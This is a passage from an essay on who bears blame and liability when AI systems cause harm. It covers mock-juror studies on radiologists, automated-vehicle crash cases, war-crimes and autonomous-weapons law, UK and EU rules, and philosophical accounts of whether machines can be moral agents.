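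Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Jurors could judge the radiologist more harshly even without believing that, because the AI's warning gave her another reason to look closely and so less excuse for missing the bleeding. How much less depends on how often the AI's warnings are false. If 80 of every 100 scans it flags show bleeding, she needs a strong reason to dismiss a warning, but if only five do, she has to dismiss nearly all of them to do her job properly. A juror who knows only that the AI was right this time can't tell how much weight she should have given its warning.

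How a hospital organises its work can also change the verdict. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up from March 2026, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent thought she had failed in her duty of care if she had looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53 per cent if she had also looked before it. With about 140 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be between 11 and 33 percentage points.

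The researchers did not examine why the extra look helped. Jurors may have seen it as a sign of care or concluded that the bleeding was hard to spot. AJMC (2026), a medical news site, adds that nobody knows whether a second look would help the radiologist if the AI had also missed the bleeding. A hospital might also introduce a hurried first look just to protect itself in court, which would do little for patients.

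Jurors who punish disagreement give doctors a reason to defer to the machine. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, told Penn State that radiologists risk too much by disagreeing, and that patients suffer unnecessary tests and anxiety as a result. A targeting officer who expects to be punished for disagreeing might likewise approve an attack he doubts.

### What people who work on automated cars think

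For *‘That’s just weird’* (2025), Milford, Elger and Shaw interviewed 46 experts on automated vehicles between March 2022 and July 2023. Thirty-three had worked directly on developing such cars, and three were involved in regulating them. The researchers asked them if it matters whether a car or a human driver makes a choice that kills someone.

Sixteen of the 46 experts said that the car does not really make the choice. One said that "decisions are not made by AI, they're made by the designers of the AI". Another thought that a human must have been in charge at some point, though "not necessarily in the last milliseconds". The other 30 did not bring this up, though they may have agreed. Joo's participants similarly considered the people behind an AI far more responsible than the AI itself.

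Some of the experts wanted a human to approve either each action or the rule behind it. Others preferred to leave the choice to a future car, because a human in an emergency acts by reflex and a machine could use more information. But one expert pointed out that a choice programmed in advance has "intent" behind it. If so, designers who decide whom a car should hit may be more to blame than a driver who swerves in panic.

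Several experts complained that nobody can trace why an AI chose as it did. Milford and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the view that designers make the decisions. The two views are compatible if the designers' decision is to release a system whose individual choices they can't explain. They would then be responsible in the same way as the air-defence engineers who knew their classifier's error rate.

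One expert suggested that bereaved families might find a death easier to accept if a machine caused it, because "there isn't a face to blame". Sparrow instead expected relatives to want to know who was responsible and why. Milford and colleagues interviewed no relatives, so their study can't show which view is right.

### When the human gets more of the blame

Much of the disagreement between the experiments comes from differences in who appears in the stories and who makes a mistake. Whoever makes the only mistake gets most of the blame, whether that is a human, like the radiologist who dismissed a correct warning, or a machine, even when a human is at the wheel. When both make a mistake, the human tends to get somewhat more blame than the machine, and the machine gets less than if it alone had made one. People may also blame a manufacturer or an employer, but only if the researchers ask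 about one. The Geneva students' answers may likewise have depended on the names they could choose from.

In the bail surveys, respondents praised human decision-makers more than AI ones when things went well, but blamed both about equally when things went badly. A person who works with a machine therefore can't always expect others to give the machine as much of the credit as of the blame.

By this pattern, people would probably judge the battery's operator fairly mildly, because the software made the same mistake she did. They would judge her much more harshly if the software had correctly identified the airliner and she had fired anyway. That difference is reasonable, since in that case she would have ignored good evidence.

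But people would also need to notice how little the operator could do with 20 seconds and a misleading number, and the experiments with outside judges hardly tested this. The second look at the brain scan comes closest to testing it, and it changed many verdicts. Researchers could test it directly by giving the operator 20 seconds in one version of the story and ten minutes in another, with or without a second radar. If people blamed her equally in all the versions, that would be strong evidence that operators get blamed for things they can't control.

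## How does the law divide responsibility in war, driving and medicine?

A criminal court could acquit the battery's operator while a civil court ordered the firm to pay the passengers' families, and neither judgment would settle whether the commander deserves blame. These outcomes would be consistent because guilt, liability and blame depend on different tests.

For a serious crime, prosecutors usually have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person did something forbidden with a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness. Someone suing for damages normally has to show only that their claim is more likely true than not. If the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that an engineer hid a failed test, a jury should acquit him of a crime but may still make him or his employer pay damages. Moral blame depends on what he actually did and knew, regardless of what anyone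 can prove, and he can deserve it even if he broke no law.

Lawmakers can also make people pay damages when they did nothing wrong, as they do with strict product liability. Courts punish some minor offences without proof of fault too, but hardly anyone would defend imprisoning a careful engineer for manslaughter.

### Honest mistakes in war

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless the statute sets a different test. Knowing a consequence means being aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events", which ICC judges have interpreted as near-certainty. Those judges do not accept recklessness as sufficient, although the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did for attacks on civilians.

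The operator believed that the aircraft was hostile, so she would not be guilty. The commander's guilt would depend on what he knew. If he had worked out that fewer than two in a hundred of the aircraft flagged beside the air route were hostile, he knew that almost every launch would hit a harmless one, and prosecutors could argue that this knowledge amounted to near-certainty. If he only suspected that the 95 per cent figure was too high, he was reckless, and if he never thought about it, he was at most negligent. He could deserve blame in all three cases, but the ICC could probably convict him only if he had done the calculation. A commander who avoids finding out how often his weapon is wrong is therefore legally safer than one who checks and keeps using it.

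The same rule applies to human crews. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a Taliban-held building. US military investigators found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but concluded that this was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none. Machine errors could make such cases, in which nobody is found guilty, more common.

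### Commanders and their subordinates

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders criminally responsible for some crimes that they neither committed nor ordered. Prosecutors have to show that:

1. forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the ICC's jurisdiction,
2. he knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or were about to,
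3. he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it, and
4. the crime resulted from his failure to control his forces properly.

Article 28's "should have known" standard is much easier to meet than intent, but the article applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Here the operator made an honest mistake, and the classifier cannot commit a crime because the ICC tries only human beings. Without a subordinate's crime, the commander is not liable under Article 28, so it does not answer Sparrow's question about whom to charge.

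Convicting a commander is difficult even when the crimes are not in doubt. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, over murders and rapes by his troops in the Central African Republic. Two years later, appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two, partly because they thought the trial judges had misjudged what he could have done from another country.

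States could extend Article 28 to machines by treating a weapon's errors as if a subordinate had committed them. Oddly, an officer would then be guilty of a war crime at the ICC if a machine he carelessly deployed shelled a village, but not if he carelessly shelled it himself. National military law offers a more natural charge. In the United States, for example, negligence is enough for dereliction of duty, and a commander who never asked what the classifier's figure meant might well be guilty of it. The penalty would be far lighter than for a war crime, but it would fit what he did wrong.

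The state can also be liable. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* compares autonomous weapons to landmines, which also kill with no human watching. After the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, a claims commission awarded Ethiopia $1.5 million for deaths and injuries from mines that Eritrea had laid. The commission held Eritrea responsible even though no one oversaw the mines once they were in the ground. This is a good precedent for making a state pay for harm done by its autonomous weapons, but it doesn't show that any officer is guilty.

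After the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the dead sued the United States and companies that had helped build the AEGIS system. In 1992 a US appeals court dismissed the case, holding that American law bars such claims against the government and its contractors when they arise from combat. Four years later, the US government agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without accepting legal liability, to settle a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. The families in the invented case might likewise get money from the state but nothing from the firm.

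### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, sets out US policy on autonomous weapons. Designers must allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces start using them, unless the deputy secretary of defence waives the review because of an urgent military need.

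A commander can exercise this judgement by choosing where and when to switch a weapon on, so nobody has to approve each attack. The directive also exempts some weapons from senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases against sudden attack, as long as they target objects rather than people. The invented battery might qualify because its official targets are aircraft, even though an aircraft may carry 200 people.

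The directive is an internal policy, not a statute. A defence secretary can change it as long as the department notifies Congress, and victims cannot sue just because someone ignored it.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, but that the convention has no protocol for them, although it has protocols for mines and blinding lasers.

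On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, covering human judgement and control, ways to reduce risk, and accountability. An earlier draft included the principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed that principle in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) but added that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Without that condition, a ministry could accept the principle and still name as responsible an operator who controls almost nothing.

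The convention's Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva, ending on 21 November, and gave the experts two years to develop an instrument. According to Anews, they may also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and the conference president, Julien Thöni, said participants settled on "develop" instead (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

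Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which had recommended a partial ban in 2021, said the conference had missed an opportunity.

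Delegates explained their reasons at a preparatory meeting in September, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria feared that each country would otherwise interpret the law in its own way, and thought that another round of discussion alone would resolve nothing. Panama complained that the experts had left out practical guidance on applying human judgement and control.

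Russia argued that international law already covers these weapons, that they could make war less harmful to civilians, and that each state should decide what form human control takes. India did not want new rules to hold back legitimate research or stigmatise the technology. The United States said the experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review.

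Russia is right that the law applies, but that does not make the law adequate. If each state chooses its own form of control, a 20-second veto could count as control. More detailed duties, such as testing a weapon in the surroundings where an army will use it, would make it easier to show that a commander was at fault. The American point about modified weapons is serious because a weapon that learns in use modifies itself, and nobody has agreed how much it may change before lawyers and engineers must review it again. That is a reason to negotiate binding rules in detail rather than avoid them.

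Any single member can block a decision under this convention. Governments have avoided this in the past by agreeing treaties elsewhere, as they did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. They could do the same for autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and a ban that leaves out the main makers of autonomous weapons would protect fewer people. South Africa, which wants binding rules, warned against moving the talks, saying that separate forums would deepen the divisions.

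### Two deaths on American roads

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation. Another prosecutor had announced in 2019, with little explanation, that there was no basis for charging Uber.

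The investigators thought that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash, so Vasquez was more than a moral crumple zone. But they also criticised Uber. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. It had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and did little to check whether that operator was paying attention.

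Criminal law deals badly with a series of decisions like these. To convict Vasquez, prosecutors had to prove only what one person did on one evening. At Uber, they would have had to find someone who knew enough about the braking, the software and the staffing to be criminally at fault, or persuade a jury to attribute the combined failures to the company. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, so it paid without a court deciding what it had done wrong.

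In August 2025, a civil jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found a driver 67 per cent responsible for a fatal crash and Tesla 33 per cent responsible (Marquette University Law School, 2025). The driver, George McGee, was travelling at about 62 miles per hour in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019, with the Autopilot system on in his Tesla Model S. He was looking for his dropped phone when the car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

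The jury had to decide whether Autopilot's design was defective. According to WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, the alleged defects were that drivers could switch it on in unsafe conditions and that it did too little to check that they were paying attention. If so, McGee's carelessness would not have surprised the system's designers. Tesla has argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", as quoted in The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash*.

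Tesla must pay more than its one-third share of the compensation because the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish Tesla and deter similar conduct. Its share of the compensation is $42.6 million, which implies total losses of about $129 million. McGee had already settled with the victims.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported on 9 November that the company was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict. Business groups support Tesla, arguing that such verdicts could stifle new products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers responds that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict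 Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether juries can tell a careful design from a careless one, because a company gains little in court by being careful if they can't.

Vasquez faced a criminal charge in Arizona, while the Florida jury was dividing damages and found the driver twice as responsible as the company. The two cases therefore don't show that Arizona blames operators and Florida blames makers.

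### Britain's immunity for the person in the driving seat

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, the government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a human watching the road. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is not criminally liable for how the car drives. If it ran a red light, for instance, she would not be guilty of dangerous driving.

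She keeps other duties, such as having insurance and staying fit to drive. The car may signal her to take over, and if she ignores the signal, she loses her immunity when the time allowed for the handover runs out. This answers Porter and colleagues' objection that nobody can take over instantly, provided regulators require enough time.

For each authorised car, a company must answer to the regulator for how the car drives. The regulator can fine the company or suspend the authorisation. Managers can be prosecuted if the company hid safety information or lied about it. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the car's insurer compensates victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

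The Act fits the control condition well, because it does not punish people for driving they were told they need not monitor. But it doesn't transfer the driver's offence to the company. If an authorised car drives in a way that would send a human driver to prison, the company might only pay a fine, unless its failures were gross enough for a charge of corporate manslaughter.

The scheme would not have given Vasquez or McGee immunity, because Uber's car was a test vehicle that needed someone to watch the road and Autopilot is a driver-assistance system. The scheme therefore depends on authorising the right cars and making sure drivers know whether theirs is authorised. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

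### When a doctor follows or overrules an AI

In American malpractice law, a doctor is liable if she harms a patient by giving worse care than a reasonably competent doctor would. Advice from an AI does not change this test. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied it to doctors who accept or reject an AI's recommendation.

| The AI recommends | If the doctor follows it | If the doctor rejects it |
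|---|---|---|
| Standard care, which is right for this patient | No harm | Harm, and probably liable |
| Standard care, which is wrong for this patient | Harm, but probably not liable | No harm |
| Unusual care, which is right for this patient | No harm | Harm, but probably not liable |
| Unusual care, which is wrong for this patient | Harm, and probably liable | No harm |

A doctor who wants to avoid being sued is therefore safest using the AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway. Patients who need an unusual treatment then lose the benefit of a program that might have spotted it. This could change, because the standard of care follows what competent doctors do. Once most of them use a program to look for brain bleeds, a doctor who refuses to use it may be negligent. The mock jurors who punished disagreement with an AI also suggest that real juries may not apply the test strictly.

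In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised that a doctor who uses AI remains responsible for the decision and should be ready to explain why she followed or rejected the AI's advice. This makes her answerable for the decision even where she is not liable for it.

US rules on software also assume that a doctor can check its recommendations. Since 2016, some decision-support programs have been exempt from regulation as medical devices if they are intended to let a health professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the program. Programs that analyse scans do not qualify. The exemption does not depend on whether she has time for that review, and a doctor with four minutes per patient may never open the explanation.

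The patient can also sue others. A hospital may have to pay for its employee's negligence, or for its own if it bought a program without checking that it worked on patients like those it treats. The maker may be liable for a defective product, though American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The maker will also point out that a doctor made the final decision.

### When the software acts without a doctor

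That last argument fails if no doctor made the decision. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system now called LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It tells a family doctor whether to refer the patient, without an eye specialist looking at the pictures. The family doctor usually can't check the result, so it would be unfair to blame her for a missed diagnosis.

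The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of such autonomous systems are best placed to manage the risk and must accept liability for misdiagnoses, for example by carrying malpractice insurance. The company behind LumineticsCore has said that it accepts this liability. In January 2026, Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Doctors review the first 250 renewals for each class of medicine, and Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance for the system.

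Such arrangements leave others with some responsibility. A clinic, for example, would still be responsible for sending blurred photographs, using the system on patients it was not designed for, or losing the referral letter.

Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

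### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions,
- stay aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse that output, and
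- interrupt the system safely.

Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is more specific than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it covers much of what an operator needs to be responsible. But Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision, and telling people about automation bias does not eliminate it. The article also does not require a person to approve each output, except in certain uses of biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match.

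The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, and road vehicles come under separate EU rules, so medicine is the main one of the three fields that Article 14 directly governs. It is not yet in force there, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, including much diagnostic software. Companies that break these rules will face fines, but Article 14 does not determine who must compensate a patient or who is to blame.

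### Who pays under the EU's new product rules?

The new Product Liability Directive partly fills that gap. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

A patient could find it impossible to prove a defect in a trained classifier, so the directive lets a court order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The company may then try to rebut the presumption.

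The directive also requires judges to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was as safe as people were entitled to expect. A manufacturer that still controls the software through updates cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared only after the sale. In many countries it can still argue that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which resembles Matthias's excuse for engineers. But that defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect, even if the company itself did not know about it.

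If *Benavides* had been decided under these rules, the victims could have claimed all their compensation from Tesla, because a third party's fault does not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes them. Tesla would then have had to recover McGee's share from him. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, which made up most of the American award.

Doctors and hospitals remain subject to each country's own negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue people whose carelessness with AI caused harm, but withdrew it in 2025. A patient whose tumour goes undetected can therefore sue the maker over a defect, the hospital over negligence, or both. But if the program finds 95 tumours in every 100, no better program exists, and the doctor used it sensibly, a court could decide that neither the program nor the doctor fell short,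 and she would lose both cases.

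## What would make a machine a moral agent?

The laws on war, driving and medicine treat a machine as a weapon or a product, never as a wrongdoer. Whether that is morally right depends on what makes something a moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be responsible for it. Most adults are moral agents and falling rocks are not, but philosophers disagree about why. Some say a moral agent must have a mind that feels and chooses, some look only at behaviour, and others ask whether it responds to moral reasons.

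Hardly anyone wants to call the air-defence battery a moral agent, so it is too easy a test. Suppose the army replaces the operator with an agent built on a language model, a program that engineers first train to predict text and then to follow instructions. The agent reads the radar tracks, the airlines' timetables and the rules of engagement. When the classifier marks an aircraft as hostile, the agent can veto the launch, and it writes a note explaining what it did. It vetoes one launch and writes that the track matches a scheduled flight and that about 180 people would die, a consequence that nothing in the classifier represents.

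### Does a moral agent need a mind?

On what Coeckelbergh (2009) calls the standard account, an action results from a mental state such as a desire or a decision, so a cat can act but a plant cannot. Few people think a cat does wrong when it kills a bird, though, so being a moral agent must require more than the ability to act.

Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, names two capacities. A moral agent must choose its acts freely, which means at least that it causes its own behaviour directly. A man whom someone has injected with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry does not choose freely. A moral agent must also know right from wrong, and for Himma this involves four abilities:

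- understanding moral concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible",
- grasping basic principles, such as the one against intentionally harming people who have done nothing to warrant it,
- noticing the facts that make a principle relevant, for example that someone is pointing a loaded gun at a person's head, and
- applying the principle correctly in clear cases, such as setting fire to a person.

Himma thinks all of this presupposes consciousness, though he concedes that none of it mentions consciousness explicitly. He argues that praise and blame are rational responses only to beings that can feel something like pride or shame, so on his view it makes no sense to blame the battery.

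Language models make it harder to infer consciousness from the four abilities. The agent at the battery uses the word "wrong" correctly, identifies the passengers as the important fact and draws the right conclusion. Either it has these abilities without being conscious, or it only seems to have them. Semler (2025) argues that moral agency does not require consciousness, and that a being could have all the capacities she considers central to it without being conscious. The research group MINT lists these capacities as action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

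Himma's point about shame still stands, but it may show only that reproaching an unconscious machine is useless, not that the machine did nothing wrong. People blame the dead, who can no longer feel ashamed. Himma could reply that the dead were conscious when they acted, so the example isn't conclusive.

### Purposes that come from the makers

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, is more interested in where a machine's purposes come from. She sets out five conditions for an action that people can judge morally:

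1. The agent has mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
2. It does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. Its internal states cause that outward event and direct it at something in the world.
4. The event has an effect.
5. The effect is on someone who can be harmed or helped.

The battery meets all but the first condition. Its internal states cause a launch, the missile destroys an aircraft, and the passengers die. Johnson thinks no computer can meet the first condition, because an intending to act comes from freedom. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each could reach a gun, but only John shoots because Jack never forms an intending to act.

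Johnson grants that a computer is directed at things in the world, but says it gets this direction from its makers and users. She compares the computer to a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the designers nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She says the same about a program that breaks into computers and improves with experience, because "it learns as it was programmed to learn". Designer, program and user act together, and people who release a program they can't predict are taking a risk.

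Johnson calls machines moral entities rather than morally neutral objects, because their design makes some human actions possible and others easier. Brey (2014) similarly proposes describing machines as "moral factors" in networks of people and things, instead of as moral agents.

People seem to judge a robot differently when they are reminded who made it. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) reports a study in which 1,002 US adults read about a runaway mine train that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it towards one. Seventy-one per cent said it was permissible for a repairman to divert the train, and the same share said so about a robot. The figure fell to 62 per cent when the story added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and it was 63 per cent when participants judged the engineers for programming the robot to divert the train. A nine-point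 difference between groups of about 250 is not very secure, and public opinion can't show that Johnson is right, but the result fits her suspicion that machines look independent when people forget their makers.

Her conclusion is too strong, though. She says that computers can never be moral agents by themselves, yet she also calls human freedom mysterious and says nobody can know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles it. Those claims better support the conclusion that we can't tell whether a computer could be a moral agent by itself. Daniel Dennett also required a guilty state of mind for murder, but he saw no reason why a future machine might not have one.

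The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argues that a robot called PERI, which either holds a globe or drops it, doesn't choose what it does. Its program determines its action, or chance does if the programmers add a random element. Sullins describes this argument in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, first published in 2006, and replies that culture, education and brain chemistry shape people too, so a test this strict might exclude everyone. He also mentions Joseph Emile Nadeau, who held that only a machine that works by strict logic could be free, and that humans are not. If requiring freedom can lead to that conclusion, freedom needs a better definition before anyone uses it to exclude machines.

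### Can something that feels nothing understand harm?

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether a zombie that gives to charity or betrays its friends could be a moral agent. She thinks not, and her reasons apply to algorithms as well:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
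2. To do that, it must understand what it means to hurt someone or give them pleasure.
3. Only a being that can feel pain and pleasure can understand this.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.

Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. If it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it moved for that reason. Similarly, a robot that carries a woman's shopping is following an instruction, and her aching arms don't matter to it. Véliz doesn't require a moral agent to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour.

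Some philosophers would object that being a moral agent just means acting like one. Véliz answers that instructions can only approximate morality. A program that must never make people cry would not vaccinate children. Programmers could add an exception for vaccines, but they can't foresee every exception the program would need. She also fears that treating algorithms as moral agents would let the people behind them escape blame.

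The vaccination example is out of date, because a current language model can readily explain why a child's tears matter less than protection from measles without anyone having to write that exception. Véliz could answer that training has only given the model better approximations, which may still fail in an unfamiliar case. That is possible, but it is a claim about reliability that researchers can test. Her worry about blame is a reason to be careful about how people treat machines, but it isn't evidence about whether machines are moral agents.

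The argument therefore depends mainly on the third step. People born unable to feel physical pain can know that burning someone is cruel, but they do feel grief and fear, so they may understand burns by analogy. An uncontroversial counterexample would have to be a being that feels nothing at all and still clearly understands suffering, and no such being is known.

Psychopaths are the closest human comparison to a machine. Véliz thinks that even intelligent psychopaths are not full moral agents, because they lack guilt and sympathy. Yet many people would blame a psychopath who murders his aunt for her money, because he knew that others considered it wrong and he could have left her alone. If these people are right, a moral agent can lack moral emotions. It would not follow that a moral agent can lack all feeling, because psychopaths feel pleasure and pain.

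Asking the language-model agent whether it feels anything wouldn't help much. It learned from text by people who have feelings, so it could describe pain convincingly whether or not it had any.

### Judging a machine by what it does

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, avoid questions about the mind with what they call "mind-less morality". They define an agent by how its state changes. Suppose that a machine is in state *s*, receives input *i*, and follows a rule *T* that gives its next state:

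*next s* = *T*(*s*, *i*)

The machine is interactive if inputs can change its state. It is autonomous if its state can also change without an input, and adaptable if the rule *T* itself can change. A machine with all three properties is an agent.

The original battery is interactive, because radar echoes change its display. It is also autonomous in this thin sense, because its 20-second clock runs down by itself. But it isn't adaptable, because its classifier stopped learning before delivery. The version that kept learning is adaptable, because it might class the same echo as harmless on Monday and hostile on Friday.

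Floridi and Sanders add that all of this depends on a level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer chooses to look at. A visitor who sees only the screen and the missiles will say that the learning battery changed its rule. An engineer may also look at the stored values that learning adjusts, and call them *w*. If she counts them as part of the machine's state, she can write:

*next* (*s*, *w*) = *F*(*s*, *w*, *i*)

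*F* includes the learning procedure, which never changes, so at her level the battery isn't adaptable and therefore isn't an agent. Whether the language-model agent is adaptable also depends on the level. If it keeps notes and acts differently after rereading them, it looks adaptable to someone who can't see the notes, but someone who counts them as part of its state sees a fixed model. This isn't necessarily a problem for Floridi and Sanders, since people wouldn't count as agents at a low enough level either.

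Floridi and Sanders then define good and evil by a threshold. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold for the battery is that it never fires at a civil aircraft, firing at one airliner makes it evil. The battery can be evil without having free will, mental states or responsibility. In *Artificial Evil* (2001), they had already argued that some harms fit neither of the traditional categories of moral evil, such as torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes.

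"On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004) calls an agent "accountable" for something if it is the source of it, and "responsible" only if it also has the right intentional states. This is an unusual use of "accountable", because it covers machines that cannot explain what they did. But the distinction is useful in practice, because investigators can identify which of several connected programs caused a death, and have it switched off, without first deciding whether it has a mind.

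The definition of evil is crude. If the threshold is no fatal mistakes, a surgeon who makes one in 30 years is evil. A looser threshold avoids this, but the definition gives no way to justify one. Véliz makes the more basic objection that calling something a moral agent already implies that it can deserve praise or blame. Johnson objects to the choice of level of abstraction, because a description that omits designers and users leaves out what matters morally. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* finds difficulties in the three criteria themselves.

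Much of this dispute seems to be about the term "moral agent". Floridi and Sanders accept that their definition also includes animals and organisations, and they call this larger class of moral agents the main drawback of their approach. If they had written "source of harm" instead, they would have kept most of the practical benefit and had fewer critics.

Sullins builds on their approach but asks for more. A robot is a moral agent, he says, if the answer to three questions is yes:

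- Does it act without anyone directly controlling it?
- Is its behaviour so complex that people have to explain it by an apparent intention to do good or harm?
- Does its behaviour make sense only if it has a responsibility to somebody?

Sullins argues that a robot's intentions and beliefs need only be apparent for it to be a moral agent. He compares such a robot to a guide dog. When a dog leads a blind person safely across a road, the trainer deserves praise, but people praise the dog as well. A robot that did a nurse's work and seemed to understand its duty to the patients could be a moral agent without being a person.

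The battery fails this test because we can explain the launch without mentioning an intention, by saying that the classifier gave a high score and the clock ran out. The language-model agent probably passes, because its commander would naturally say that the agent wanted to spare the passengers and took its duty to them seriously.

But he might say this only because he doesn't know how the agent works. If researchers could one day explain every veto by the model's internal calculations, they would no longer have to mention intentions, and the agent would stop being a moral agent even though nothing in it had changed. Sullins could reply that neuroscientists might explain people the same way, and that both explanations are at the wrong level for everyday dealings. The robot nurse would then still count as a moral agent, but a machine could also easily pass the test by pretending. A firm could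 train a simple chatbot to talk constantly about its duties, and its customers might be unable to explain its behavior any other way.

### Does the machine respond to moral reasons?

A more demanding test is whether a machine responds to reasons. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control, human responsibility depends partly on this ability. Researchers can test for it by changing a morally important fact and checking whether the machine's decision changes. They can then change something unimportant, such as the wording, and check whether the decision stays the same.

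The battery does badly because it would treat a full airliner and an empty one alike if their radar echoes matched. When it spares an airliner, that is because people labelled similar echoes as harmless, and it was those people who had a reason to spare such aircraft.

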